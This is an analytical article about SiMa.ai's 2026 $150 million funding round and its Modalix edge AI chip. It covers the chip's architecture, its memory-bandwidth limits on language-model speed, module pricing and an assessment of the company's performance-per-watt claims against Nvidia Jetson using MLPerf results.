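# SiMa.ai's $150 million funding round and its bid to rival Nvidia in edge AI chips

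## The September 2026 funding round and the company

SiMa.ai, a company in San Jose, California, designs low-power chips and accompanying software for running artificial intelligence inside robots, drones, cars and cameras. On 28 September 2026 it announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. The company calls the round its Series C, which is usually a startup's third major sale of shares to private investors, though SiMa.ai also raised money several times between its Series B and Series C. It says it has now raised $500 million since its founding. It markets its chips as a cheaper, less power-hungry alternative to those of Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips.

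Fidelity Management & Research Company, which manages the Fidelity mutual funds, and the venture capital firm Amplify led the round. Six other earlier backers invested again: Dell Technologies Capital, StepStone Group, Maverick Capital, Point72, +ND Capital and Alter Venture Partners. The new investors were J.P. Morgan, Baron Capital, AllianceBernstein and the State of Michigan. These names come from the company's press release, as reported in Evertiq's *SiMa.ai raises $150 million in Series C to scale Physical AI* (2026).

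Hart (2026), in *SiMa.ai Bags $150M at $1.45B Valuation for Edge AI Chips*, wrongly counts Fidelity among the new investors. Fidelity led an $80 million round in May 2021 (*SiMa.ai Raises $80 Million in Series B Financing Led by Fidelity*, 2021), and SiMa.ai named it as an existing investor in 2022 and 2024. Amplify invested even earlier, in the company's first seed funding, and its partner Mike Dauber was on the board by 2020. Both firms that led the 2026 round therefore already owned part of the company. This is common, but it affects how well the price shows what the company is worth, because a higher valuation also raises the paper value of the shares existing investors hold. The four new investors had no such shares. Evertiq's account doesn't break down the $150 million by investor, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed.

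Before the announcement, Stephanie Palazzolo and Anissa Gardizy reported in The Information's *Edge Inference Chip Startup SiMa.ai Raising at $1.4 Billion Valuation* that the company was in talks to raise more than $100 million at about that valuation, citing two people with knowledge of the round. SiMa.ai's final valuation was slightly higher than the reported figure and well above the $960 million that PitchBook, a financial-data firm, had listed after the company's 2025 round.

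### Why a robot carries its own computer

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, over many examples until its outputs are good enough. Inference means running the trained model to get an output, such as the position of every pedestrian in a camera frame. A chatbot's inference usually happens in a distant data center. Edge AI is inference on or near the device that collects the data.

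Physical AI is the industry's newer name for AI in machines that sense and act in the world. *Physical AI custom chip startup SiMa.ai raises $150M at $1.45B valuation* (Dotson, 2026) gives the self-driving car as the standard example, since it senses the road with cameras and laser imaging and must stop at red lights. Physical AI overlaps with edge AI, and a delivery robot that navigates the pavement on its own is an example of both. A fixed camera that counts shoppers is only edge AI, because it doesn't move anything.

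Distance is one reason not to leave all this to a data center. If sending a camera frame to a server and getting a response takes a tenth of a second, a drone flying at 15 meters per second travels 1.5 meters in that time and could hit a branch. Synopsys, a chip-design software company that works with SiMa.ai, makes the same point about delay in *Harnessing Machine Learning for Embedded Edge Systems*. Radio links also fail, and a drone that loses its signal behind a hill still has to avoid obstacles.

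Delay and lost connections are reasons to do the computing on the machine itself, but battery life and heat limit how much it can do. On a drone with a 100-watt-hour battery and a half-hour flight, a processor that draws 60 watts would use 30 watt-hours, and one that draws 10 watts would use 5, leaving the rest for the motors. Streaming video to a server also uses battery power, since the radio runs off the same battery. Nearly all the electricity a chip draws ends up as heat. A data center removes that heat with fans and chilled liquid, while a sealed camera on a pole has only its casing to release it.

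SiMa.ai set out to solve this problem. "Power is the limiter," its founder, Krishna Rangasayee (2020), wrote in *Reshaping the Machine Learning Landscape at the Embedded Edge*. On the blog of Arm, whose processor designs go into most phones, SiMa.ai said most devices of the time managed 4 or 5 trillion operations per second (TOPS) per watt, and that it was aiming for a peak of 10. The argument is strongest for machines that fly or walk, which may be why the company now leads its pitch with drones and humanoid robots. It is weaker for a factory robot arm, which has mains power and can use a nearby server over a network cable.

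SiMa.ai sells a system-on-chip (SoC), a single chip that combines general-purpose processors, an accelerator for the arithmetic of AI models, memory controllers and external connections. Its current SoC, Modalix, is the company's second generation. Many customers buy such a chip as part of a module, a small board that holds the SoC and its memory and plugs into the customer's own circuit board. This spares a robot maker the difficult work of wiring a fast chip to fast memory. Nvidia also sells its Jetson computers for robots and other devices as modules.

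### From 2018 to the Series C

SiMa.ai says it started in November 2018. Before that, Rangasayee had spent 18 years at Xilinx, a maker of reprogrammable chips, and had then been chief operating officer of Groq, another startup that designs chips for inference. Press coverage generally treats him as the sole founder, but the 2020 post also lists Steven Rosston as "Founder and Executive Chairman". Moshe Gavrielov, who ran Xilinx for ten years, joined SiMa.ai's board in 2019 and became chairman in 2021.

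By May 2020 the company had just over 35 employees, a finished architecture and no chip to sell. Dell Technologies Capital led its $30 million Series A that month, which brought total funding to $40 million, according to Fenwick, the law firm that represented SiMa.ai in the deal. Rangasayee was already claiming that the design would process 30 times as many images per second per watt as the alternatives. When the first-generation chip shipped in August 2022, the company was advertising a tenfold advantage. That is still a very large claim, but the drop is a reason for some caution about multiples that a chip company quotes before its chip ships.

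The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made that first chip on a 16-nanometer process, which was already old by then. SiMa.ai aimed the chip at computer vision, which lets cameras recognize things, and raised more money while it went on sale. In October 2022 the company announced another $67 million in *SiMa.ai Welcomes New Investor MSD Partners Bringing Total Investment to $187 Million* (2022). CIO Insider's *Silicon Valley's SiMa.ai Raises $ 13 Million from Investors* (2023) reported that it added $13 million the following June from investors including VentureTech Alliance, a fund with close ties to TSMC.

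Then generative AI changed what customers might want from a chip inside a machine. In April 2024 SiMa.ai raised $70 million in a round led by Maverick Capital and promised a second-generation chip for early 2025. *SiMa.ai Secures Funds and Readies New Generative Edge AI Platform* (2024) marks the shift from recognizing images to running models that also produce text and speech. Maverick led again in August 2025, when the company raised $85 million and StepStone Group joined as an investor. The company's vocabulary had changed along with its product, from transforming "the embedded edge" in 2021 to scaling "Physical AI" in *SiMa.ai Raises $85M to Scale Physical AI, Bringing Total Funding to $355M* (2025).

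Micron, a large maker of memory chips, followed in April 2026 with what SiMa.ai called a strategic investment, meaning one by a firm with its own business interest in the partnership. Micron has such an interest because Modalix uses its low-power memory and SiMa.ai sells modules with that memory already on the board. The announcement, *SiMa.ai Secures Strategic Investment from Micron* (2026), does not give the amount.

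| Announced | New money | Company's running total | New investors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $30 million | $40 million | Dell Technologies Capital |
| May 2021 | $80 million | $120 million | Fidelity, Adage Capital |
| October 2022 | $67 million | $187 million | MSD Partners |
| June 2023 | $13 million | $200 million | VentureTech Alliance |
| April 2024 | $70 million | $270 million | Maverick Capital, Point72, Jericho |
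| August 2025 | $85 million | $355 million | StepStone Group |
| April 2026 | undisclosed | none given | Micron |
| September 2026 | $150 million | $500 million | AllianceBernstein, Baron Capital, J.P. Morgan, State of Michigan |

Until 2025, SiMa.ai's reported funding totals match the sum of its rounds to the million. The latest total of $500 million was probably rounded, since the earlier $355 million plus the new $150 million comes to $505 million, before any separate investment by Micron. It is unclear whether the $150 million includes Micron's money. If it does, the real total is about $505 million; if not, the total is higher by whatever Micron invested. Micron is not on the list of Series C investors, which suggests a separate investment, but neither the April release nor Evertiq's account of the September release explains this. The difference is small relative to the total, but the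 $500 million is best read as an approximate figure.

### What the money is for

SiMa.ai has named two uses for the money. One is Palette Neat, the software environment it launched in June 2026, in which AI agents help developers build applications for its chips. The other is new hardware, which the company expects in the first half of 2028 and says will deliver 1,000 dense TOPS. "Dense" means that the figure counts every operation and isn't inflated by assuming the chip can skip a fixed share of a model's weights because they are zero. Modalix is rated at 50 TOPS, so the company is promising a twentyfold increase in theoretical peak performance from one generation to the next.

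The new hardware will include machine learning IP and chiplets as well as SoCs, according to *SiMa.ai raises $150m at $1.45bn valuation to rival Nvidia at the edge* (Dina, 2026). The IP is a design that another chipmaker licenses and builds into its own product. A chiplet is a small piece of finished silicon that a manufacturer joins with others inside one package. Both would let a company with its own chip program, such as a large carmaker's supplier, use SiMa.ai's accelerator without buying a whole SoC. SiMa.ai is targeting drones, humanoid robots, driver assistance and AI-powered car cockpits.

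Evertiq does not report how the money will be split between software and silicon, but the timing matters more. The first half of 2028 is 15 to 21 months after the announcement, and until then SiMa.ai will be competing against Nvidia with Modalix. Palette Neat is the part of the plan that can help soonest, because better software makes the existing chip easier to adopt.

### The claim to rival Nvidia

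Rangasayee, the company's founder, says the new money will "catapult us into a dominant position" and secure "an undeniable lead in the Physical AI race". He calls physical AI "the gateway to a $50 trillion market". That figure is close to half the world's annual economic output, so it cannot be an estimate of spending on chips.

Rangasayee says competitors are "repurposing their cloud offerings", meaning that they sell robot makers technology that began in the data center, where power is plentiful. A company that designs for robots from the start can leave out whatever they don't need, and so do the same work with less power. The criticism is only partly fair to Nvidia, whose Jetson modules are made for devices and have power limits to match. The shared technology is also a selling point, because developers can use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, both on the data-center machines where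 they train a model and on the robot that runs it.

Rangasayee makes a more specific claim in Koetsier (2026), a summary in *AI Eating The World?* of an article for Forbes, that SiMa.ai's chips deliver twice the performance of Nvidia's Jetson Orin on a fifth of the power. That is ten times the performance per watt, the multiple SiMa.ai advertises on its website. But Jetson Orin is a family of modules that differ widely in speed and power draw, and neither the module nor the AI model used in the comparison is identified in the summary, so nobody outside the company can check it.

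SiMa.ai says Thor, the generation of Jetson after Orin, is too expensive and uses too much power for machines that a manufacturer wants to build in large numbers. Koetsier also relays the claim that a customer can move existing CUDA code to SiMa.ai's software in a day. The 2028 chip is supposed to double Thor's performance. Customers can now test the Orin and software claims on hardware they can buy, but the chip meant to outperform Thor is more than a year away, and Nvidia will keep developing its own chips in the meantime.

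## How SiMa.ai's Modalix chip works and what limits it

Modalix, SiMa.ai's current system-on-chip, combines several kinds of processor in a package 25 millimeters on each side. Each processor handles a different stage of turning camera input into a robot's decision, so a single frame passes through most of the chip.

### The path of a camera frame

A typical color sensor records only one color at each pixel, through a mosaic of filters. Modalix's image signal processor, an Arm design, fills in the missing colors and cleans up the picture. It accepts up to 24 bits per pixel, according to SiMa.ai's *Machine Learning System on Chip MLSoC Modalix Product Family* (2025). That range helps a car's camera keep detail in both a dark tunnel and its bright exit.

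The frame then goes to the computer vision unit, which consists of four Synopsys EV74 cores running at 1 GHz. These cores apply the same instruction to many pixels at once. They can shrink the frame to the size the AI model expects and convert its pixels to the right number format.

The machine learning accelerator runs the model and does by far the most arithmetic. For a pedestrian detector, the output might be a list of boxes, each with a confidence score. Eight general-purpose Arm Cortex-A65 cores run the customer's program, which might discard duplicate boxes and then signal the motors to brake. A separate circuit compresses the video if the robot has to record or transmit it.

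An on-chip network connects these parts to each other and to 8 MB of on-chip memory. That memory can hold an uncompressed high-definition color frame (about 6 MB) but not a 4K one (about 25 MB), so larger data has to go to the main memory chips beside the SoC. The accelerator probably has its own memory that the 8 MB figure doesn't include. SiMa.ai listed 4 MB for its first-generation chip, but *MLSoC* (Dhruvanarayan and Bittorf, 2023), a company talk at the Hot Chips conference, showed 100 small processing tiles with 256 KB each and another 10 MB around them.

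In the same talk, they argued that competing accelerators run only the model and leave the rest of the job to other hardware. This is a fair criticism of add-on accelerator cards but a much weaker one of Nvidia, whose Jetson Orin chips also have an image signal processor, Arm cores and video circuits.

TSMC makes Modalix on N6, a 6-nanometer process, according to SiMa.ai's *Introducing Modalix SoM*. The table compares Modalix with SiMa.ai's first-generation chip, using the company's product briefs, *Machine Learning System on Chip (MLSoC)* (2023) and *Modalix MLSoC* (2026).

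| | First generation | Modalix |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 16 nm | 6 nm |
| Accelerator's rated peak | 50 TOPS | 50 TOPS |
| Arm Cortex-A65 cores | 4 at 1.15 GHz | 8 at 1.4 GHz |
| On-chip memory | 4 MB | 8 MB |
| Main memory type | LPDDR4 | LPDDR5 |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 60 GB/s | 102 GB/s |
| Image signal processor | none | Arm Mali-C71AE |

Modalix has the same rated peak performance as its predecessor, but it can accept a raw camera feed, has twice as many Arm cores and can read its main memory 70 percent faster. For language models, the memory speed matters most.

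### A schedule fixed in advance

Reading a number from memory outside a chip can take hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it. A chip can therefore save a lot of power by moving data less often and using less circuitry to schedule the transfers.

A graphics processor makes many of those decisions while a program runs. Its hardware selects which group of calculations to start next, keeps recently used data in caches in case the program uses it again, and settles conflicts when several units try to use the same memory at once. This lets it run almost any program, but the control circuits take up space and use power even when a program doesn't use them.

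SiMa.ai moves most of these decisions into its compiler, the software that translates a trained model into instructions for the chip. Shah, Kotler and colleagues (2022) described the idea in a patent that SiMa.ai owns, and a related patent application, *Scheduling Off-Chip Memory Access for Programs with Predictable Execution* (2022), describes the steps. The compiler first calculates how long each multiplication will take and assigns it to a tile at a particular clock cycle. It then works backwards to find when each batch of weights must arrive and schedules the reads from main memory so that the weights arrive on time and the reads never collide.

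In the application's example, a read takes 400 cycles. If a block of work first needs the data 100 cycles in, the block can start 300 cycles after the read begins, and the data will arrive just in time. The tiles don't check that it is there. Because the timing is already set, the accelerator doesn't need the circuits that a less predictable design uses to check data and resolve conflicts.

Dhruvanarayan and Bittorf list a "compiler driven statically scheduled mesh" among the features of SiMa.ai's first chip, so the design in the patent application seems to have reached a product. SiMa.ai's Sudarsanam (2025) describes in *Implementing Multimodal GenAI Models on Modalix* how the Modalix accelerator runs one layer of a model while it loads the weights for the next.

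SiMa.ai has also tried to reduce how much data its chip moves. Vision models rely on convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image. A common method first copies each overlapping patch of the image into a large table, so with a 3-by-3 kernel most pixels are copied nine times. *Efficient Convolution of Multi-Channel Input Samples with Multiple Kernels* (Shah and Dhruvanarayan, 2022) describes a way to get the same result without the copies. The chip takes one kernel position at a time, multiplies the pixels by the weights for that position, and adds up the nine partial results.

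A fixed schedule reduces flexibility. It works well for a vision model that does exactly the same work on every frame, but it is harder to use with language models. They store results for every earlier token (a word or part of a word), so the amount of data grows as a conversation goes on. SiMa.ai's software for these models, described in *LLiMa* (2025), therefore compiles many versions of parts of the model, for example one for the first 128 tokens and another for the next 128. A single version sized for the longest conversation would waste work on empty space at the start.

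The software also supports a limited set of models. In *GenAI with LLiMa*, SiMa.ai lists about twenty model families and excludes models with 10 billion or more parameters (the values a model learns in training). The language models it has compiled and published for Modalix accept at most 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words of English. A robot maker that wants to try a new kind of model may have to wait for SiMa.ai to support it, while an Nvidia user can often run it soon after release, though perhaps not very efficiently.

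SiMa.ai's design also differs less from graphics processors than the company implies. Nvidia's chips contain dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, and several Orin modules have a separate deep-learning accelerator. There are good engineering reasons to expect SiMa.ai's design to use less energy on vision models, but a buyer can't work out from them how much less.

### What 50 TOPS means

Most of an AI model's arithmetic consists of multiply-accumulate steps, in which the chip multiplies a weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. The industry counts each step as two operations. A chip's theoretical peak is therefore:

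**TOPS = multiply-accumulate units × 2 × clock rate ÷ 1 trillion**

The first-generation accelerator had 100 tiles running at 1 GHz. The talk doesn't give the size of each tile's grid of multiply-accumulate units, but a guess of 16 by 16 would mean 25,600 units and a peak of 51.2 TOPS, close to the advertised 50. The chip reaches its peak only if every unit has numbers to multiply on every clock cycle.

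The peak also depends on the number format. INT8 stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 in 8 bits. BF16 uses 16 bits (one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction), so it covers a very wide range with two or three significant decimal digits of precision. FP4 has only 4 bits and can represent at most 16 values. Smaller formats need simpler circuits, so the same area of silicon can usually do more operations per second with them. Nvidia quotes its highest figure for Jetson Thor in FP4, so that figure isn't directly comparable with an INT8 one.

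Converting a model to a smaller format is called quantization. Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5. With 8 bits, the software can divide this range into steps of about 0.004, and a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.122. With 4 bits, the steps are about 0.07 wide, and the same weight becomes 0.143, an error of 16 percent. Better methods of choosing the steps reduce the error, but some loss often remains. *EdgeCIM* (Bazzi, Rakka and colleagues, 2026) collects published test results for several small language models. Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged 68.7 percent before quantization, 68.9 percent with 8-bit weights and 67.4 percent with 4-bit weights. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost more, falling from 65.6 to 61.0 percent at 4 bits.

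Companies also differ in whether they count skipped calculations in their TOPS ratings. Nvidia's recent graphics processors can skip half the weights if two in every group of four are zero, which doubles their theoretical peak. Nvidia rates its Jetson Orin Nano Super at 67 TOPS with this skipping (sparse) but only 33 without it (dense). Developers get the benefit only after forcing half of a model's weights to zero, which can reduce accuracy. SiMa.ai doesn't label the 50 TOPS as dense or sparse in its briefs. The figure is probably dense, because the briefs don't mention skipping zeros and the first chip's rating can be calculated without it. If so, the fair comparison with the Orin Nano Super is 50 TOPS against 33.

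*Modalix System on Module (SoM)* (2026), SiMa.ai's product brief, gives the same 50 TOPS rating for BF16, INT8 and INT16. This is plausible for BF16, because its significant digits fit in an 8-bit multiplier if the chip handles the exponent separately. The INT16 rating is harder to explain, since a 16-bit multiplier needs roughly four times the circuitry of an 8-bit one. Either SiMa.ai built full 16-bit multipliers and switching to INT8 doesn't speed up the arithmetic, or 50 TOPS is the peak for INT8 and the brief lists the other formats only because the chip supports them.

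The second explanation seems more likely. The distributor Macnica lists "INT8 / INT16" beside the first-generation chip's 50 TOPS, but Dhruvanarayan and Bittorf give that figure specifically for INT8. Sudarsanam also writes that operations such as matrix multiplication run more efficiently in INT8 on Modalix. An earlier edition of the chip's brief, *Modalix MLSoC* (2025), rated it at "25 to 50" TOPS without explaining the range. The lower figure could reflect half speed at 16 bits or a lower clock rate. A customer whose model needs 16-bit arithmetic throughout should measure its speed on the chip before counting on 50 TOPS.

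### Why memory limits language models

A vision model uses the same weights at many positions in an image, so the accelerator can do many calculations with each weight it reads from memory. A language model generates text one token at a time and uses nearly every weight just once per token, so it does far fewer calculations per read. The weights of a model with billions of parameters don't fit on the chip, so the accelerator has to read them all from main memory again for each token.

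SiMa.ai's scheduling method, described in *Scheduling Off-Chip Memory Access for Programs with Predictable Execution*, assumes that arithmetic takes longer than moving data. That is true when a chip multiplies two large matrices, because n-by-n matrices need about n³ multiplications but contain only about n² numbers. It is not true when generating a token, which means multiplying a matrix by a single column and takes n² multiplications for n² weights. The accelerator then finishes its arithmetic early and waits for data, however good the schedule is.

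The maximum speed is easy to calculate. Modalix has a 128-bit memory interface, and each of the 128 data lines carries 6,400 megabits per second:

**128 × 6,400 megabits per second ÷ 8 = 102.4 GB/s**

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB at 4 bits per weight. Modalix can read 4 GB at most 25.6 times a second, so it can't generate more than about 25 tokens per second. With 8-bit weights, the model takes up 8 GB and the limit is about 13. Reading the 4-bit weights takes 39 milliseconds per token, while the roughly 16 billion operations each token requires would take only a third of a millisecond at 50 TOPS, so doubling the TOPS would barely change the speed.

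Speculative decoding can get around the limit. A smaller model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so one read of the weights can yield more than one token. Sudarsanam said in 2025 that SiMa.ai intended to add this. Some newer models also reduce the data read by using only a fraction of their weights for each token. The calculation applies to models that use all their weights and generate one token at a time, which appears to be how SiMa.ai's published speeds were measured.

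SiMa.ai posts its own results for models it has compiled for Modalix. The models include *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-GPTQ-a16w4*, *LFM2-2.6B-a16w4*, *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-GPTQ-a16w4* and *Qwen3-8B*, all with 4-bit weights for text generation. The limits in the table come from the calculation above, using each model's rounded parameter count.

| Model | Parameters | SiMa.ai's tokens per second | Memory limit | Share of limit |
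|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-GPTQ-a16w4* | 1 billion | 68.8 | 205 | 34% |
| *LFM2-2.6B-a16w4* | 2.6 billion | 38.4 | 79 | 49% |
| *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-GPTQ-a16w4* | 7 billion | 14.6 | 29 | 50% |
| *Qwen3-8B* | 8 billion | 9.4 | 26 | 37% |

All four run at a third to a half of the limit. Some shortfall is normal, because no chip gets the full theoretical bandwidth from its memory and the model also has to read its stored results for earlier tokens. But the 8-billion-parameter model is 36 percent slower than the 7-billion one, much more than the difference in size would explain. Better software could probably speed it up without any change to the chip.

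SiMa.ai's figures over time also fit the memory explanation. TimesTech's *SiMa.ai Expands ONE Platform with MLSoC Modalix for AI* reported that the company promised more than 10 tokens per second on Llama 2 7B when it announced Modalix. In February 2025 Sudarsanam reported 6.8 on a 7-billion-parameter model that used mostly 8-bit arithmetic, and predicted that 4-bit weights would help because they would load faster. The later 7-billion-parameter model, with 4-bit weights, runs at 14.6. The speed roughly doubled as the data halved, although the two models aren't identical and the software also improved.

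Reading a prompt puts more load on the chip's arithmetic units, because the model can process many tokens together. Modalix takes 2.15 seconds to read a 1,024-token prompt with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. That requires about 14 trillion operations, so the accelerator averages roughly 7 TOPS, or 13 percent of its rated peak. With the LFM2 model, it averages about 14 TOPS on a prompt of the same length. Sudarsanam acknowledges that SiMa.ai designed Modalix mainly for convolutional vision models, and these results are consistent with that.

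Nvidia's Orin modules have the same memory limit. Nvidia rates both the Orin NX and the Orin Nano Super at 102 GB/s, the same as Modalix, and the larger AGX Orin at 205 GB/s. Bazzi and colleagues compared their simulated chip with the AGX Orin and the Orin Nano Super on a 3-billion-parameter language model. Their ratios imply that the AGX Orin was 1.8 times as fast as the Nano Super, which is close to its twofold advantage in bandwidth and far below its fourfold advantage in advertised TOPS.

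Modalix therefore has no built-in speed advantage over an Orin NX in generating text, and the AGX Orin's speed limit is twice as high. SiMa.ai can still win by using less power at the same speed. Its published speeds are fast enough for a spoken conversation, which Sudarsanam says needs at least 3.5 tokens per second. But those speeds would be a problem for a robot that has to reason at length before acting, since generating 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take over a minute with the 7-billion-parameter model.

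Sudarsanam also wrote that the design "easily" scales to Llama-3.3-70B. With 4-bit weights, that model takes up 35 GB, more than the largest Modalix module holds, and a single chip with enough memory couldn't generate more than three tokens per second. SiMa.ai offers to combine two or four chips, which adds memory bandwidth but also increases power draw.

### What "under 10 watts" covers

The 2026 edition of SiMa.ai's brief for the chip, *Modalix MLSoC*, says the chip runs generative AI "at under 10 watts" but doesn't give a maximum power draw. *Multi-Modality* (2026), which describes a talking-assistant demo, also advertises less than 10 watts, with speeds of up to 13 tokens per second. It doesn't specify whether the power figure includes the memory or the rest of the board. In 2025, Sudarsanam gave a "sub-15W system power budget" for a similar system.

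SiMa.ai published more detail about its first-generation chip, but the power figures depend heavily on how much of the hardware they cover. *Machine Learning System on Chip (MLSoC)* gives 5 watts at 50 TOPS for the accelerator alone, or 10 TOPS per watt, the target the company announced before it had a chip. For the whole chip, Dhruvanarayan and Bittorf give 8 to 10 watts on typical work and a thermal design power (the heat the cooling system must be able to remove) of 15 to 20 watts. *MLSoC Dual M.2 Production Board* (2024) gives 10 to 15 watts for a complete board on typical workloads.

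"Under 10 watts" therefore probably describes the Modalix chip doing typical work. The module also has to power its memory, and it loses some electricity converting the voltage. A drone maker has to plan the battery and cooling for the worst case. SiMa.ai has that information, but *Reference Documents* shows that customers need an account to see the module's current draw and must ask the company for its thermal design guide. The 60-watt power adaptor in *Modalix Development Kit 3.0* (2026) doesn't show the module's maximum power draw, because it also has to supply a storage drive and anything plugged into the USB ports.

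### Module prices and the memory shortage

SiMa.ai announced prices in August 2025 in *SiMa.ai Next-Gen Platform for Physical AI in Production*. The module started at $349 with 8 GB of memory and $599 with 32 GB, for customers buying 1,000 units. A development kit cost $1,499.

Memory has become much more expensive since then. HIPER Global's *Memory and SSD Supply Chain Update* (2026) reports that contract prices for ordinary DRAM, the chips used as main memory, rose 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026. It also cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce of another 58 to 63 percent rise in the second quarter, which would roughly triple the price in six months. Makers of similar products have already passed on higher costs. Raspberry Pi raised the price of its compute modules in October 2025, and the module maker SolidRun warned customers about price increases in January, according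 to CNX Software's *Electronic components price and lead time increases announced across the board* (2026). Deloitte doesn't expect new factories to bring relief until 2029 or 2030, according to its *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected*.

SiMa.ai's 2026 briefs don't include prices, so it isn't clear whether the 2025 prices still apply. In August 2025, *MLSoC Modalix SoM* listed 8 GB and 32 GB versions. By June 2026, SiMa.ai had added a 16 GB version, and *Modalix System on Module (SoM)* marked the 32 GB version "Special Order". The company doesn't explain why, but a memory shortage would be an obvious reason to stop stocking the largest version.

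The 2025 prices allow a rough estimate of the effect. The 32 GB module cost $250 more than the 8 GB module, or about $10 per extra gigabyte. If that difference was entirely the cost of memory, and memory prices tripled, the 8 GB module would cost SiMa.ai about $170 more to make and the 32 GB module about $670 more. The real increases are probably smaller, because the $250 presumably included some profit and SiMa.ai may have a supply contract. Micron's investment may also help it obtain memory. Even so, a robot maker should get a new quote before using the 2025 prices of $349 and $599 in a budget.

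## What has been measured of its performance per watt

Since 2022, SiMa.ai has advertised ten times the performance per watt of the alternatives. In September 2026, Rangasayee said its chips deliver twice the performance of Nvidia's Jetson Orin on a fifth of the power, which is also a tenfold advantage in performance per watt. The public evidence shows a much smaller advantage. In reviewed tests from 2023, SiMa.ai's first-generation chip did 1.45 times as much work per joule as a Jetson AGX Orin when processing one image at a time, and up to 1.85 times as much as an Nvidia entry when processing several at a time. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of Modalix, its current chip.

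### Which Orin, and at what power

The tenfold claim is older than Modalix. When the first chip went on sale, Rangasayee said the company had set a goal of a tenfold improvement at its founding, according to *SiMa.ai Launches "Effortless ML" MLSoC Chip, Evaluation Board*. SiMa.ai repeated the number in 2023 in *SiMa.ai is the first startup to participate and achieve winning results*. In January 2025 it promised that Modalix would be "consistently more than 10X compared to alternatives" in a press release that ManufacturingTomorrow ran as *SiMa.ai Begins Sampling of MLSoC Modalix*. The company's home page, *Scaling Physical AI*, still advertised "10X the performance per watt" in September 2026.

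In those four years SiMa.ai replaced its chip with one made on a much newer manufacturing process, and Nvidia's products changed too. A measured ratio would have changed with them, so the tenfold figure looks more like a design goal that became a slogan. The 2025 release also promises the tenfold gain only to applications that "run completely on" SiMa.ai's chips.

In his newer claim, Rangasayee at least names a competitor. A second summary by Koetsier limits the comparison to "comparable Jetson Orin products", but still doesn't specify the module, AI model or number format. The missing module matters because Nvidia sells seven Orin modules, with different power ranges. According to Nvidia, the AGX Orin 64GB, one of the largest, has power settings from 15 to 60 watts, while the Orin NX runs at 10 to 25.

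SiMa.ai advertises Modalix at under 10 watts. A module that uses five times as much power would draw up to 50 watts, which is twice the Orin NX's maximum but within the range of the AGX Orin 64GB. Modalix would find it very hard to double the AGX Orin's speed, because the AGX Orin peaks at 275 sparse TOPS, or about 138 dense, against 50 for Modalix. Doubling the speed of an Orin NX is more believable, but Modalix would then have to run on 5 watts or less to use a fifth of the power.

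A comparison needs to specify the module's operating mode as well as its name, because its owner can change how fast it runs. *Pagoda* (2025) measured an AGX Orin running BERT, a language model that reads text but doesn't write it, on batches of 32 inputs. In the fastest mode, the board drew 62.2 watts and took 1.9 seconds per batch. With fewer processor cores and slower clocks, it drew 15.6 watts and took 16.7 seconds. Multiplying power by time gives about 119 joules per batch in the fast mode and 260 in the slow one. The slow mode draws a quarter of the power but uses more than twice the energy because the board runs for much longer. A competitor could therefore double its apparent advantage by testing Nvidia's board in an unfavorable mode.

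### How MLPerf measures energy

MLPerf is the AI hardware industry's standard benchmark, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes the results twice a year. Companies test their own hardware, and a committee and other entrants review the results before publication. In the "closed" division, all entrants run the same trained model and must stay within a set margin of its original accuracy. SiMa.ai entered this division in the edge category and included the optional power measurement.

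*MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan et al., 2024) describes the measurement procedure. A second computer synchronizes its clock with the device, starts the test and logs readings from an approved power analyzer. A trial run finds the highest current and voltage so that engineers can set the analyzer to a narrower, more accurate range for the real run. That run must last at least 60 seconds, and the device repeats the work if it finishes sooner. SiMa.ai says it averaged over ten minutes.

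In the single-stream test, the device receives one image at a time. The score is the energy used per image, roughly the average power multiplied by the time per image. In the multi-stream test, the device receives eight images at once.

The analyzer measures the power drawn by the whole system, including memory, voltage conversion and idle ports, so a company cannot quote the power of its accelerator alone. Tschand and colleagues also warn against using a chip's thermal design power instead of measuring, because it often greatly overstates the power the chip draws.

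The method is weaker for small devices because analyzers become less accurate with power adapters under 75 watts. It also covers only running the model, not preparing the images, which SiMa.ai designed part of its chip to do. Still, several Nvidia employees co-wrote the paper, so SiMa.ai can fairly say that it competed under rules its rival helped to write.

### The first chip against Jetson Orin

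SiMa.ai first entered the MLPerf benchmark in April 2023, in version 3.0. It ran ResNet-50, a 2015 model that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. *SiMa.ai Wins MLPerf™ Closed Edge ResNet50 Benchmark Against Industry ML Leader*, by the company's engineering chief (Hegde, 2023), reports that SiMa.ai's hardware used 15.29 millijoules per image and Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin used 22.19, or 1.45 times as much.

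TSMC made SiMa.ai's chip on a 16-nanometer process that Hegde places two generations behind Orin's. Newer processes generally need less energy for the same calculation, so beating Orin with an older one suggests that the design itself is efficient, at least for this kind of model.

Hegde also says that SiMa.ai won on speed, at 1.2 milliseconds per image, but Nvidia had entered its Orin in MaxQ, a power-saving mode. Mobileye's *Benchmark Comparison*, which promotes a competing car chip, lists the AGX Orin at 1.64 milliseconds on ResNet-50 in MaxQ and 0.64 with no power limit. By these figures, SiMa.ai's chip was faster than the Orin in MaxQ but about half as fast as the Orin with no power limit.

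The published figures also reveal how much power each system drew:

**15.29 millijoules ÷ 1.2 milliseconds ≈ 12.7 watts**

If Mobileye's MaxQ figure comes from the same round of the benchmark, the same calculation for Orin gives 22.19 ÷ 1.64, or about 13.5 watts. SiMa.ai's system would then have drawn almost the same power as Orin, rather than a fifth of it, and would have used less energy mainly because it finished each image sooner.

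SiMa.ai entered the same chip again that September. In *SiMa.ai Surpasses the Industry ML Leader Again* (2023), it reported 20 percent better single-stream performance per watt without changing the hardware, which would reduce energy use to about 13 millijoules per image. It also claimed up to 85 percent better multi-stream efficiency than Nvidia. The release mentions both the Orin NX and the AGX Orin, but its footnote identifies the Nvidia entry used for the 85 percent comparison only by number. According to TimesTech, SiMa.ai also cites results from March 2024, which were also for the first-generation chip.

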